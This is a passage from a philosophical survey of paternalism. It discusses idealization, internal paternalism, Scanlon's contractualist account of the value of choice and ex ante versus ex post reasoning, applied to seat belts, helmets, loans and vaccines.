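### The charge of arbitrariness

If different idealizations lead to different conclusions, a paternalist can pick the one he likes. Kim (2023), in *Paternalism, respect and dialogue*, argues that only our own ranking of values could make us prefer one idealization to another. Her example is professional boxing, and she draws on Loïc Wacquant's study of boxers on the South Side of Chicago. The boxers know that others exploit them, and compare themselves to whores, slaves and stallions. They keep boxing partly because they can win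 without flattering a boss, and partly because each believes he will be the exception who becomes rich and famous.

Experts who want a ban on boxing might claim that Jim, a boxer, would accept it if he were ideally rational. Kim gives Jim a counterpart who, like Rawls's parties, does not know how much pain or risk he can tolerate. This counterpart might choose a society that bans boxing. He might equally choose one that allows it, in case he turns out to love the sport, and reason that he loses nothing because he can always decline to box. That last step is too quick, because he might fail to decline, and people insure themselves against their own folly for that reason. But Kim is right that rationality alone does not settle whether he should rank safety above having more options. She adds that any principle for ranking them would need a further idealization to justify it, and so on without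 end.

Kim thinks the individualized version fails too. VanDeVeer has to separate what impairs Jim's deliberation from what belongs to his character, and Jim's appetite for danger could be either. Normal deliberation also differs from ideal deliberation only in degree, so any line between them seems arbitrary.

This proves less than she claims. Nobody thinks it arbitrary to treat drunkenness as an impairment, and the drunk usually agrees the next day. Not every case is unclear just because some are, and VanDeVeer, who presumes that interference is wrong, can leave the person alone in the unclear ones. He would count a boxer's groundless belief that he alone will escape injury as a mistake, but would treat a boxer's love of risk as his own unless there is evidence to the contrary. Kim's argument does show that anyone who goes further needs a reason for idealizing in one way and not another,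 a demand that Enoch has tried to turn into a test.

Kim proposes that policymakers and citizens work out together, by exchanging reasons, what is in the citizens' interest. She is just as critical of people who simply let others choose. If the brother hears that his sister prefers to go on smoking and never asks why, he is humouring her as he might a small child. He ought to question her reasons and let her question his. Kim regards this questioning as a form of paternalism, though one that respects the sister as an equal, whereas Mill would have called it persuasion and allowed it freely. Kim's advice is good, but it leaves unclear what the brother may do if they still disagree, because she opposes coercing people without regard to their own view of their good but also denies that autonomy outweighs everything else.

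### Internal and external paternalism

A paternalist could instead use only standards that the person herself might come to accept. Ben-Moshe (2023), in *Internal and External Paternalism*, develops this idea through the case of Mr. R., a 42-year-old married father of three. A horse throws him during a competition, and he will need a wheelchair and a ventilator for the rest of his life. A few days later, with his mind unimpaired, he asks to have the ventilator disconnected. But two years earlier he had told his wife that she and the children mattered most to him, and that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition. An intern recommends refusing his request because she thinks the trauma has cut him off from the values he has long lived by.

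A doctor might give blood to a Jehovah's Witness against his will because their society thinks such religious beliefs mistaken. This paternalism is external, because the doctor corrects the patient by a standard from outside him. The intern instead appeals to Mr. R.'s own values, which makes her paternalism internal. Ben-Moshe allows two versions of the self that supplies these values. The "true self" consists of a person's deepest and most stable commitments, and we look for evidence of it in the past. The "ideal self" is the person as they would be with a fuller imagination or more coherent values, and the evidence for it is often a present inconsistency. For example, Mr. R. might want to die at once but also say that he most wants to see his son get married next year.

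Ben-Moshe recognises that a patient may resent his ideal self's orders as much as a stranger's. He therefore also asks whether the patient could come to recognise the authority of the standard by deliberating from his present point of view. A change of mind caused by a blow on the head or some other nonrational conversion would not count. Ben-Moshe argues that paternalism is easiest to justify when the standard comes from the patient's own values and the patient could reach it by his own reasoning.

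This helps to sort the brother's candidates. The generic rational person is an external standard unless the novelist shares that person's values. The sister with different values is also external if the novelist could become her only through a conversion. But if the novelist says that nothing matters more to her than seeing her granddaughter grow up, her brother can point out that her smoking endangers something she has chosen for herself, and she may agree.

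Ben-Moshe suggests that internal paternalism is a kind of soft paternalism, because it protects people from choices that are not fully their own. This stretches the category a long way. Most of us hold inconsistent values most of the time, so our choices would usually be open to correction. The intern also does not need internal paternalism at first, because Mr. R. wants to do something irrevocable a few days after a catastrophe, and Feinberg's sliding standard would already justify a pause to make sure he means it.

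The two views differ over what happens after the pause. What someone could come to accept depends on how long others keep talking to him, and Mr. R.'s reasoning might just as easily make him more certain that he wants to die. His remark to his wife is also weaker evidence than it looks, because he made it before he was paralysed. Ben-Moshe accepts that the doctors must give way at some point. If Mr. R. still prefers to die after talking through his situation over a long period, they should concede that this may be what he really values, and continuing to insist otherwise may be "mere bluff". Ben-Moshe also wants the doctors to know the patient well, or to consult people who do. He leaves open whether the risks of allowing such paternalism outweigh its benefits.

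In the meantime the intervener must not damage the reasoning he is relying on. Michael Cholbi ranks paternalistic acts by how far they replace a person's rational agency with the paternalist's. He distinguishes the power to recognise that an aim is worth choosing, the power to select among aims, and the power to pursue the aims selected. If the brother hides the cigarettes, he interferes mainly with his sister's power to pursue her aims. If he exaggerates the dangers, he distorts her choice among them, and he could learn nothing from her agreement about what she would accept if he were honest. He has also been arguing with her about smoking for thirty years, so he has much less reason than the intern to think that she only needs more time.

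## Scanlon's test of reasonable rejection, 1986–1998

The brother could not decide what to do about the cigarettes by consulting an idealized version of his sister, because different versions gave different answers. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon offered a way to argue about interference without imagining such a person. Under his approach, the brother would consider a general rule that permits people to do what he has in mind, then ask what objections those living under the rule could raise and what objections others could raise to not having it. Scanlon introduced this view, which he called contractualism, in a 1982 essay, applied it to choice and paternalism in lectures at Oxford in 1986, and developed it at length in his book *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998).

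### Objections in place of agreement

Scanlon (1986), in *The Significance of Choice*, holds that an act is right if it accords with principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for "informed, unforced general agreement". The 1998 version instead defines an act as wrong if any set of principles that passes this test would forbid it. Everyone involved is looking for principles that others could accept too, so nobody may reject a principle just because another would suit her better.

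To apply the test, we compare the burdens a rule would place on people in each position it affects with the burdens the alternatives would place on others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, if a rule burdens me but every alternative burdens somebody else more, I should withdraw my objection. A drunk driver cannot reasonably reject a rule that lets his friends keep his keys until morning, because without it other people on the road may die. Paternalistic rules are harder to assess because they restrict the same people they protect.

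Unlike Rawls, Scanlon uses no veil of ignorance, so people know who they are, and he relies on their wish to justify themselves to one another. He does not need to predict what they would agree to, so he avoids Ronald Dworkin's objection to hypothetical contracts. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) somewhat regrets the name "contractualism" because it suggests that morality rests on an actual or hypothetical agreement. He thinks morality rests on facts about the reasons people have to accept or reject principles.

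A legislator who defends a helmet law in this way claims to have taken the motorcyclist's reasons for objecting as seriously as anyone else's. He does not claim that she has consented or would consent, so she cannot rebut him by saying that she never agreed. She can still argue that he has weighed her reasons badly.

On Scanlon's test, other people's reasons count whether or not the person objecting to a rule cares about them. Scanlon contrasts this with the view of Gerald Gaus, another American philosopher, who held that each person must have sufficient reason, by her own standards, to prefer a moral rule to having no rule. Scanlon objects that one person who thinks the needy undeserving could then veto any duty to help them. Similarly, a single rider who cares nothing for safety might be able to veto a helmet rule on Gaus's view, but on Scanlon's she has to answer the riders who want its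 protection.

### Whose reasons count

Because principles apply to many people whom nobody knows individually, Scanlon compares what he calls generic reasons, which we can see people have because of their general characteristics rather than every detail about them. Anyone who rides a motorcycle, for example, has reason to want to avoid a head injury and also to want control over her own keys. Voorhoeve, in *Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility*, finds two arguments for this restriction in the 1998 book. The first is that we owe one another things that are useful in many kinds of life, such as health, but not the success of every private project. The second is that if our duties varied with every detail of each person's situation, we would all have to gather a great deal of information and would often be unsure what we owed.

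Objections must also come from individuals. In one of Scanlon's examples, a technician is in great pain in a television transmitter room, and nobody can help him without interrupting a match that many people are watching. A utilitarian might add up the viewers' enjoyment until it outweighs the pain. Under the 1998 test, we compare the technician's pain with what any single viewer would lose, so the size of the audience makes no difference. For the same reason, a government cannot defend a paternalistic law just by totalling the years of life it saves. It must identify someone with a strong objection to being left unprotected.

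A utilitarian may ask why it is reasonable to reject a rule that produces the most happiness overall. In *Contractualism, Root and Branch*, Darwall finds Scanlon's 1982 answer not wholly satisfying and suggests that the view rests on individuals' equal standing to demand justifications from one another. That explains why the view excludes total happiness, since nobody experiences the total and could complain of losing it. Scanlon now thinks he was wrong to rule out all adding up across people, a change that matters most for rules that help most people and harm a few.

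A person may object to living under a rule as well as to its effect on her on one occasion. Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, imagined that Grey could give White an organ, which would shorten Grey's life by a few years but give White many more. Parfit thought contractualism would require Grey to do this. Scanlon replies that if people could demand organs whenever they would benefit more, nobody's organs would be secure. White could then lose his new organ to someone with a greater need.

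Some people might still sensibly prefer to live under such a rule, giving up secure possession of their organs in return for the right to demand an organ. But Scanlon argues that that preference would not entitle them to impose the rule on others who could just as sensibly prefer the opposite. When both options are reasonable, people also have a reason to want to choose for themselves. This exposes a gap in the insurance argument for paternalism. A rider who would take out the helmet policy has shown that it is a reasonable choice for her, but a legislature that makes it compulsory also takes the decision away from riders who could reasonably refuse.

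### What a choice is worth

Scanlon's account of why people want to decide for themselves starts from the idea that it is often good for a person if what happens depends on how she responds to the alternatives under the right conditions. In his 1986 lectures he distinguished three kinds of value a choice can have.

When Scanlon goes to a restaurant, he wants his choice from the menu to determine what he is served, because he will probably get something he likes. This is the *predictive* value of choice. It falls if he is drunk, knows nothing about the cuisine or is eager to show off his French. It also depends on how else the decision could be made, since a friend who knows the food might order better for him than he would.

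Scanlon wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, although she would be more likely to get something she liked if she chose it. The present means more if it reflects his feelings about her and his memory of what she enjoys. He called this the *demonstrative* value of choice. This value can also be negative, as when he would rather not decide whether a friend or a stranger gets a job. *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* (Scanlon 2013) gives the extreme case of Sophie, whom a guard forces to choose which of her two children will live. It would have been better for her if the guard had chosen, because then nobody could take the outcome as a sign that she loved one child more.

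In the restaurant, he might insist on ordering for himself, even if he gets a worse meal, to avoid publicly admitting that he is ignorant of food and wine. The choice has *symbolic* value here because people normally expect a competent adult to make it. Teenagers have the same kind of reason to feel humiliated when their mothers insist on choosing their clothes.

These values help classify older arguments against paternalism. Mill's claim that people know their own circumstances best concerns predictive value, and his claim that a man's way of life is best because it is his own comes close to demonstrative value. Berlin's complaint that paternalism is an insult concerns symbolic value. Scanlon's account lets us ask how much of each value is at stake in a particular choice, which is sometimes very little.

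### The four conditions

Scanlon used the three values to identify four conditions under which a legal restriction for people's own good is likely to seem justified. People who make the choice are likely to suffer a very serious loss, and the circumstances in which they choose make choice a much weaker means of avoiding it. They would lose minimal demonstrative value if the law took the choice away. The tendency to choose wrongly is also widely shared, so the argument for the law does not treat any particular group as inferior.

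The requirement of serious loss ensures there is something worth preventing, and each of the others checks one of the three values. Scanlon offered the requirements as part of a full account of paternalism, and did not claim that every justified restriction must meet all four. None of the four refers to consent. The person's will still matters, but through her reasons for wanting to make the choice.

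Scanlon thought the word "paternalism" gets its bitterness from cases where people disagree about whether the loss is serious or the choice foolish. Those who make the choice may see no mistake in it and attach demonstrative value to it. They then resent a law that treats them as less than fully competent when, in their view, they only have different values from the majority. He did not think this resentment need extend to laws on wages and working hours, which people sometimes also call paternalistic.

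### Normalized value and unusual people

Legislators who apply these conditions have to decide how much a choice is worth, and to whom. Scanlon defined the *fully individualized value* of a choice as the value a particular person should give it in advance, in light of her aims, her habits and how well she is likely to choose. She may actually value it differently, because she may overrate her skill or self-control.

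People designing a law or an institution do not know these individual values. Scanlon thought that they argue instead from *normalized value*, "a rough assignment of values to categories of choice" that they take to be a fair starting point. We assume, for example, that it is very important for people to choose what they wear and whom they live with, and much less important for them to choose what others wear, even though some people would disagree. We also assume that people have normal foresight and self-control.

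A person with unusual values can therefore lose something she cares about deeply while legislators count the loss as small. Their judgement depends largely on how they categorise the choice. Having to wear a helmet seems a trivial burden if they regard it as safety equipment, but not if they regard it as a matter of what a person wears, which is one of Scanlon's own examples of an important choice. A Sikh who will not give up his turban can appeal to religious observance, which most people recognise as important even if they do not share his faith. A rider who cares about feeling the wind on her scalp more than almost anything else has no such category to appeal to.

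Scanlon called letting people choose for themselves at best a partial solution to the difficulty. People differ in how much they value having a choice, and in how much they value choosing whether to have it. Some drivers want the law to make them wear a seat belt, and leaving the decision to them denies them that. He acknowledged that justifying normalized standards is a difficult problem in moral theory, and did not try to solve it in the lectures.

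The best defence of such standards is that legislators cannot know everyone they legislate for. It barely helps a friend or relative. The novelist's brother knows how much smoking at her desk means to her, so he cannot excuse himself by saying that most people would not miss it. VanDeVeer's question of what this particular person would agree to suits him better, though a legislature could not answer it for millions of people.

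### The hazardous-waste case

Scanlon also considered what people owe a person before they may leave her to bear the consequences of her own choice. He imagined town officials who must dig up hazardous waste from an illegal dump near people's homes and move it to a safer site to keep it from eventually seeping into the water supply. The work will release a chemical that can damage the lungs of people who are particularly sensitive to it. The officials put up fences and signs, wet the material down, carry it in covered trucks and warn everyone to stay indoors. Some people are still exposed, and a few of them suffer lung damage.

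One injured man never heard the warnings and went out for his usual walk. An injured woman heard them but did not take them seriously, and climbed the fence to see how the work was going. Most of us feel that she has less ground for complaint than he has. On what Scanlon calls the Forfeiture View, this is because she knew of the danger and chose to face it, and so gave up her right to complain. Her choice need not have been foolish for this to be true, since a third person who decides, after careful thought, that finishing an outdoor project is worth the risk at her age also gives up her complaint on this view.

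Scanlon offered a different explanation. The officials did as much as anyone could reasonably expect to protect the walker, but they did not manage to make what happened to him depend on his choice, which is a protection everyone would want. The woman who climbed the fence had that protection as well as the others. She is responsible for her injury because she had the choice under good conditions, and the fact that she made it matters only as a sign that she had it. To support this, Scanlon described a man who heard the warning, forgot it and was exercising in his yard when the trucks went by. He never decided to take the risk, yet he cannot complain either if the officials did enough to warn and protect him. Scanlon later gave a milder example, in which he forgets to collect his shoes and tennis racquet from a gym that has told him it is closing. The owners may give them away, although he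 never decided to part with them.

The two explanations matter for paternalism because, under the Forfeiture View, harms that people choose to risk would have no weight when we decide what the rules should be. On that view, a rider who could easily avoid a head injury by wearing a helmet could not cite the injury as a reason for a helmet law. Scanlon replied that we know in advance that we often choose badly, sometimes even when we know better, so it is reasonable to want some protection against our own mistakes. The rider's freedom to wear a helmet therefore does not settle whether the law may require one.

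This justifies only limited protection. Most of us look after our own safety more carefully than others would. We also don't want the trouble of supervising other people's choices, or to have them supervise ours. Scanlon concluded that it is often enough to give someone the opportunity to avoid a danger under favourable conditions, and that whether she avoids it is then up to her. How favourable the conditions must be depends on the danger.

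### What changed in 1998

*What We Owe to Each Other* kept this account of choice but renamed predictive value "instrumental" value and demonstrative value "representative" value. Scanlon also distinguished the kind of responsibility that bears on blame from "substantive responsibility", which concerns how people's claims on one another should depend on the choices they have. For example, a smoker may have behaved foolishly and still have a claim to treatment.

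In the book, Scanlon also claims to explain less of morality than he had in the 1982 essay. Scanlon (2025) recalls in *Morality and Responsibility* that by the time he wrote the earlier book he had recognised moral faults that his test does not explain, such as failing to care about developing one's talents. A person may be at fault for wasting her talents, but the test cannot show from this alone that she wrongs anybody.

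Scanlon also considered the possibility that, in the waste case, the warning itself made the woman curious enough to climb the fence, and that she would have stayed at home if nobody had told her about the work. The warning would then have done her no good. Scanlon answered that people in general have reason to value being warned, because it usually leads them to avoid harm. He therefore judged her situation by generic reasons, as he had earlier judged it by normalized value.

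Voorhoeve tests this answer by giving the officials a choice between two campaigns. They can send an ordinary warning to everyone, knowing that one person will visit the site out of curiosity and ruin her lungs. Or they can produce a more vivid warning that will persuade everyone who receives it but, because it costs more, will miss one man, who will go for a walk and suffer the same injury. Most people would prefer the ordinary warning, since the curious visitor could at least avoid the harm. Voorhoeve thinks Scanlon cannot explain this preference. If choice matters here only because it helps prevent injury, the ordinary warning is worth nothing to the visitor. The officials also cannot plead that it would be too costly to learn how individuals will react, because they already know that one person will react this way, even if they do not know who.

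This objection seems right about the cost of information, and it applies to safety laws too. A government may know from experience that some drivers will ignore every warning about seat belts. It cannot then claim to have done enough for these drivers merely because warnings work for most people. Voorhoeve proposes that we consider both the outcomes a person could reach and how well placed she is, given her dispositions, to reach the good ones. That would still give the man who hears nothing priority over the curious visitor, but would also count in favour of protecting people who predictably choose badly.

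### Seat belts, mountains and loans

A driver who doesn't wear a seat belt is unlikely to be badly hurt on any one trip. Hardly any safety law would meet a strict reading of Scanlon's requirement that the loss be likely and very serious, so we should let it cover a small risk of disaster. Choice protects drivers poorly because they decide whether to wear a belt hundreds of times a year, usually while thinking about something else, and are nearly always unharmed when they leave it off. This lapse is also so common that a seat belt law doesn't single anyone out.

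The case depends on the requirement that people lose little demonstrative value. Scanlon considered the loss trivial, and thought a choice with some pressure attached, such as a fine or a buzzer, was significantly better than a choice without it. He acknowledged that other people see even a brief buzzer as a significant loss. The law meets the requirement if the loss is measured by normalized value, because driving without a belt expresses nothing for most people. A driver who disagrees can fairly say that the law gives his loss less weight than it has for him.

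The motorcyclist has a somewhat better case. Some riders see riding without a helmet as part of who they are, and a helmet law applies only to a minority whom others may already think reckless. A legislature that also makes car drivers wear seat belts can answer the second complaint by pointing out that it treats everyone as prone to the same carelessness.

High mountaineering is more dangerous than driving without a belt, so it meets the requirement of serious loss more easily. A ban still fails, as it did for Gerald Dworkin. On Scanlon's conditions, it fails because it would destroy the demonstrative value of climbing, which lets climbers show skill and courage. Better evidence that climbers choose badly would not be enough to justify the ban. If thin air clouded their judgment near the summit, so that they pressed on when they should turn back, choice would protect them poorly at that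 point. But a rule that made guides turn their parties back at a fixed hour would take much less away from climbers than a ban, and would be easier to defend.

Suppose that a law makes borrowers wait seven days before any loan of more than half a year's income becomes final. A borrower who cannot repay may lose her home, and the wait takes away little of her choice's demonstrative value, since the decision remains hers. The deciding consideration is that her choice protects her poorly when she signs. She may be sitting opposite a salesman who tells her that the offer ends tonight, with forty pages of terms that she has no time to read. Even if the lender discloses everything, she does not choose under good conditions when nobody could absorb the terms in the time allowed. In a week she can read them, work out the payments and ask somebody she trusts.

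The same reasoning limits the law. A borrower who has already spent a month comparing loans gains nothing from another week, and has to wait only because lenders cannot easily tell her apart from other borrowers. If she needs the money by Friday to stop another lender from taking her house, the delay may cause the loss it is supposed to prevent, so the law should include an exception for emergencies. If the legislature imposed the wait only on people with low incomes, it would have to justify exempting richer people, who also sign loans they regret.

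## Applying the contractualist test to laws that cover many people, 2006–2025

A law that makes every borrower wait a week for a loan protects people who would otherwise sign after an hour with a salesman, but it also delays careful borrowers. Legislators can rarely tell careful people from careless ones, so they write one rule for both, and people who need no protection bear part of the burden of protecting the rest. The law may only inconvenience a careful borrower, so its defender has to explain why she should put up with it for the sake of people who choose badly, rather than for her own good.

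### Comparing the heaviest burdens

The American philosopher Peter de Marneffe criticised principled opposition to paternalism in "Avoiding Paternalism" (2006). In *Liberalism and Prostitution* (2010), he argues that most prostitution is voluntary, but that some paternalistic laws about it violate nobody's rights, provided the work commonly harms those who do it in the way feminist critics describe. He pays particular attention to psychological harm, according to a review in Times Higher Education. He does not endorse the outright prohibition typical of the United States, and he thinks even the best argument for legal but regulated prostitution is paternalistic.

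In an essay on drugs, de Marneffe used a test that *De Marneffe and Shapiro on Drug Legalization*, a set of study notes on Knowt, calls the "burdens principle". Under this principle, a government may not burden a person with a coercive policy unless somebody else would bear a burden at least nearly as great without it, and officials must have good enough evidence of this. A paternalistic restriction is wrong only if it violates the principle in how it treats the person restricted.

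Suppose that Anna could sell sex for three years, save money and leave unharmed, while Beth would be left with lasting depression after doing the same. A law that keeps many women out of the trade deprives Anna of her savings and spares Beth her illness. If Beth's burden without the law is about as heavy as Anna's with it, the law passes the contractualist test, regardless of how many women are in each position. But if the police enforce the law by arresting the women, both may end up with criminal records, and the law could then impose the heavier burden and fail the test. Critics of drug laws similarly argue that the laws do more damage than addiction.

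Anna can object that the law burdens her because of Beth's weakness. A defender of the law may answer that either policy burdens someone. If the trade is open to Anna, it is also open to Beth on the day she cannot pay her rent, and Anna has no special claim to laws designed for people as steady as she is. The defender can add that the law isn't paternalistic towards Anna, since it restricts her for Beth's sake, not her own.

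This answer overlooks that Beth, unlike Anna, can say no. How far that protects her depends on her circumstances, as with the warnings in Scanlon's waste case. A woman of thirty with other work is already well protected, but a woman of nineteen who owes money to the man making the offer has very little protection. We should therefore compare Anna's loss with the burden Beth still faces after we allow for the quality of her choice. That favours a higher minimum age, or a waiting period before a woman can get a licence, over a law that closes the trade to everyone.

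The burdens principle also seems to permit a ban on mountaineering, which both Gerald Dworkin and Scanlon would reject. If the mountains stay open, some careless climber will die on them, and his death is a heavier burden than anyone else's loss of a favourite pursuit. Whether the principle does permit the ban depends on whether we take the burden to be the death of the climber who falls or the small risk of death that each climber runs.

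### Fates and prospects

Contractualists who reason *ex post* compare how people actually fare under a rule, while those who reason *ex ante* compare people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Scanlon at first defended an ex post view, as Suikkanen notes in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*.

Suppose a million drivers never wear seat belts, and a law would make all of them wear one. Over ten years the belts would save the lives of 100 drivers but kill 2 who would otherwise have lived, perhaps by trapping them in a car that has gone into a river. Nobody can tell beforehand who these 102 people are.

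Ex ante, each driver has a 100-in-a-million chance that the law will save her life and a 2-in-a-million chance that it will kill her, so her risk of death falls by 98 in a million. If dying would take 15,000 days from her life, she gains an expected 1.47 days, or about 35 hours. Fastening a belt twice a day, at five seconds each time, takes about ten hours over the decade. Unless she minds the belt far more than most people do, she has no complaint against the law, but she would have one if the legislature did nothing.

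If complaints are judged ex post, a driver who drowns because of her seat belt and a driver who goes through a windscreen because no law made him wear one both have as strong a complaint as anyone could have. Scanlon's 1998 theory lets the number of people on each side break such ties, so the 100 prevail over the 2, and the law passes the test on this reading as well.

The readings give different verdicts when the injuries are unequal. Suppose the belts prevented 100 cases of permanent paralysis in one leg, and no deaths, but still killed 2 drivers. Judged ex post, the law fails, because death is much worse than losing the use of a leg and the complaints of the hundred cannot be added together. To judge it ex ante, let full health count as 10, life with a paralysed leg as 8 and death as 0. Each driver then loses an expected 0.0002 without the law (100 in a million times 2) and only 0.00002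 with it (2 in a million times 10), so a driver who thought only of herself would want the belt.

Johann Frick made this the main argument for the ex ante view in *Contractualism and social risk* (2015), though Aaron James had already defended judging risks by people's prospects in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012). Frick imagined a virus that will kill a million children unless doctors give them one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs. The second gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of complete recovery and a 0.1 per cent chance of death. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, works through the choice for one child, Ann, using the same scale of 0 to 10. She can expect 8 from the first vaccine and 9.99 from the second, so anyone who cared only about Ann would choose the second. The same is true of every other child.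 If doctors choose the second vaccine and a child dies, they can still say that they did what was best for that child on what they knew, which they could not say to any of the children if they chose the first.

Rüger reports that Scanlon has since changed his position and credited Frick. *The Luckless and the Doomed* argues that the ex post view is still a live option, but accepts that it appears to forbid many risky activities that most of us think permissible and valuable.

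For protective laws, the ex ante view has the advantage of keeping the mountains open to climbers. On the figures used earlier for the insurance policy, a ban would give each climber an expected 120 days of life. A casual climber would give up 20 days of life to keep climbing, so he is 100 days worse off if the mountains stay open. A devoted mountaineer would give up 1,000, so she is 880 days worse off if they close. Her complaint is stronger, so the ex ante view rejects the ban however few people share it, whereas the result of the insurance calculation depended on how many did.

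### What ignorance can justify

Rüger's main objection is that the ex ante view gives too much weight to what we happen not to know. He describes a villain who has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, 25 of heavy glass and one of ordinary glass. You can see that Zeta is in the ordinary one. You must choose whether the villain shoots at her box, which will kill her, or at the 25 others, where flying splinters will permanently disfigure the hostages and reduce each life from 10 to 9.5. A contractualist spares Zeta, because none of the others faces a loss anywhere near as great as hers.

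If the boxes are opaque, neither you nor the hostages know who is in which box. Each hostage then has an expected value of 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box, because the chance of escaping unhurt is 25 in 26, and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. An ex ante contractualist must therefore let the person in the ordinary box die, although that person stands to lose exactly what Zeta did. With fewer than twenty heavy boxes, an ex ante contractualist would save the person in the ordinary one, even though adding boxes makes nobody's injury worse. Rüger sees this as the adding up of small harms that contractualism was supposed to prevent.

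Ex ante contractualism does seem to add up benefits and burdens across people. When everyone faces the same odds, each person's prospect is the average outcome, so the view approves the same policies as a utilitarian who maximises the total. This holds for the seat belt law. If buckling up took twenty seconds instead of five, each driver would spend about 40 hours to gain 35, and the ex ante view would reject the law although 98 more people would die without it.

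Safety regulators often know that a measure will kill a few people but not which ones. Rüger imagines a vaccine that cannot work for 1,000 children with a certain gene. The doctors have tested everyone but lose the records before telling anybody the results. On Frick's view, the vaccine was impermissible while the doctors had the records, because 1,000 identified children would certainly die, and the one that paralyses a leg was preferable. Once the records are gone, every child again has a 99.9 per cent chance of survival and the vaccine becomes permissible, although neither the children nor the vaccine has changed. By this reasoning, a government could defend a seat belt law more easily if it never investigated whom the belts might kill.

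Frick has a partial answer. He says officials may act on a child's odds when finding out more would take more time or money than we can reasonably expect them to spend, which implies that they may not plead ignorance when they could easily remedy it. If a ten-minute examination would find the drivers whose necks a belt would break, the state should offer it and exempt those drivers. But this does not help with the lost records or the hostages, where nobody could find out.

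*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting people's complaints only for objective risk, meaning chance in the world itself, and not for our ignorance. The person in the ordinary box would then have a full complaint, since where he is sitting is not a matter of chance. But it is hard to say when a risk is objective. A driver's weak neck, the ice on the bridge and the speed of the lorry may settle beforehand whether her belt kills her. If so, there is nothing to discount, and the proposal comes close to the ex post view. Rüger doubts that objective chances of this kind exist.

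The ex ante view also has trouble explaining compensation. Suppose a driver drowned trapped in her seat belt, and her family asks the state for money. On the ex ante view, the law was in her interest when the state passed it, so it is hard to see what complaint the family could inherit. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism cannot explain why, in many cases, we owe compensation to the victims of risks that we were right to impose. An ex post contractualist can explain it more easily, because he does not discount her death for how unlikely it was. The state does seem to owe the family something, since it ordered her to wear the belt.

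### Unusual drivers and trapped miners

Suppose that the drivers are no longer all alike, and that one has burn scars that make a belt painful. He would give up forty days of life to avoid wearing one, while each of the others stands to gain 35 hours of life from the law. His complaint is now the strongest on either side, so on the ex ante view he can defeat a law that would save 98 lives. Anyone with a large enough burden would have the kind of veto that Scanlon disliked in Gaus's theory. An exemption for drivers with a doctor's letter would solve the problem in this case, but officials cannot verify every burden so easily.

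Frick met a version of this problem in the case of Jones, a miner who is trapped underground and will die unless his employers pay for a costly rescue. The same money would reduce the risk of a fatal accident from 3 per cent to 1 per cent for 100 future miners, saving two lives on average. Frick would rescue Jones, since no future miner can complain of a difference in risk of more than two percentage points. He thought that an ex post contractualist would have to let Jones die, because two deaths outnumber one. Rüger replies that such a contractualist may consider how likely the deaths are, and that the chance of two or more miners dying is only about 60 per cent.

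With 1,000 future miners, the expected deaths rise to twenty. Frick admits that his theory "goes too far" if it still favours Jones, and suggests supplementing it with a separate concern for the overall loss of life. Rüger replies that ex post contractualists could add the same concern to solve their own problems, and that a theory has little value if it needs a supplement whenever it gives a wrong answer. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, likewise finds that ex ante contractualism matches our intuitions about many conflicts between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk, but perhaps not all of them.

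A seat belt law is a clear case of saving the greater number by giving each person a tiny benefit. The ex ante view supports it as long as the burdens are tiny too. If some drivers bear a heavy burden and officials cannot exempt them, justifying the law requires either Frick's supplement or some other way to count the 98 lives.

### Letting people sign out

An easier way to spare careful people might be to let them exempt themselves. A rider who had thought about helmets could sign a form, and the law would apply only to the rest. On what Scanlon calls the will-based view, her signature would settle the matter, because a person has a basic moral power to give up a right by choosing to. He rejects this view, partly because it does not match our judgments about real signatures. Suppose a distracted man at a climbing gym signs a waiver without reading it. He never decided to give up any claim,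 but the waiver may still bind him because the staff did what they could to make him understand it. By contrast, people who click "Agree" to install software would not owe the software company half their income, even if the small print said so.

For Scanlon the difference depends on how much is at stake for the person who signs, and on how others would be burdened if we did not hold him to it. When the stakes are very high, perhaps only explicit and deliberate consent protects people well enough. A helmet form that riders could sign at the petrol station would therefore do little good, because riders who were late or careless would sign it just as they now leave their helmets at home. A form that took effect a month after an interview would better separate riders who had thought about the choice from those who had not, although it would inconvenience careful riders.

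The reasoning in the waste case also applies to health warnings. Scanlon remarks that nobody values the opportunity to choose cancer, although we may want other choices that carry that risk. A warning may not be enough protection, so a government cannot defend itself just by pointing out that a smoker read the warning on the packet.

### One person at two times

Sometimes the person who suffers from carelessness is the careless person twenty years later. In Arneson's example, young smokers know that older smokers tend to regret having started. If we treated the older self as a separate person who could object to a rule that left cigarettes on sale, her lung disease would easily outweigh the younger self's loss of a pleasure. Tobacco laws would then resemble laws against harming other people, and might not count as paternalism.

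This argument implies too much, because each self could then complain about nearly everything the other did. A woman who spends her twenties practising the violin would harm the older self who wishes she had studied medicine, and one who saves all her money would deprive her younger self of holidays. It would also be odd to forbid trade-offs within a life for the reason we forbid them between lives. We object when one person suffers so that others may gain, because their gain does not compensate the one who suffers. When a patient has a painful operation at forty in order to walk at sixty, the person who suffers also gets the benefit.

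It seems better to treat the two complaints as reasons of one person, who can add them up. Scanlon accepts adding within a life even where he is wary of adding across lives. He cites Parfit's point that an act of pollution may shorten each person's life by less than a minute, yet many such acts can do a person serious harm. A driver's risks add up in the same way. On the figures above, leaving her belt off for one trip adds about one chance in 75 million to her risk of death, which few people would take even slight trouble to avoid. Over ten years and some 7,300 trips, the added risk is about one in 10,000. A rule that covers all her trips lets her compare the totals, which she never has occasion to do when deciding about a single trip.

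Her burdens also add up. A protective law that takes ten hours of her time over a decade is a small burden, but fifty such laws would take three weeks. A principle that permits every law this light permits all fifty, so she may object to their combined burden.

Adding up a smoker's reasons does not show that someone else may act on the total. If it would be equally sensible for her to accept or refuse the risk at sixty for the pleasure at twenty, Scanlon's point about organs applies to her too, and she has a further reason to want the decision left to her. That further reason is much weaker if she started at fifteen and could no longer easily stop at twenty.

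### How Scanlon now counts people

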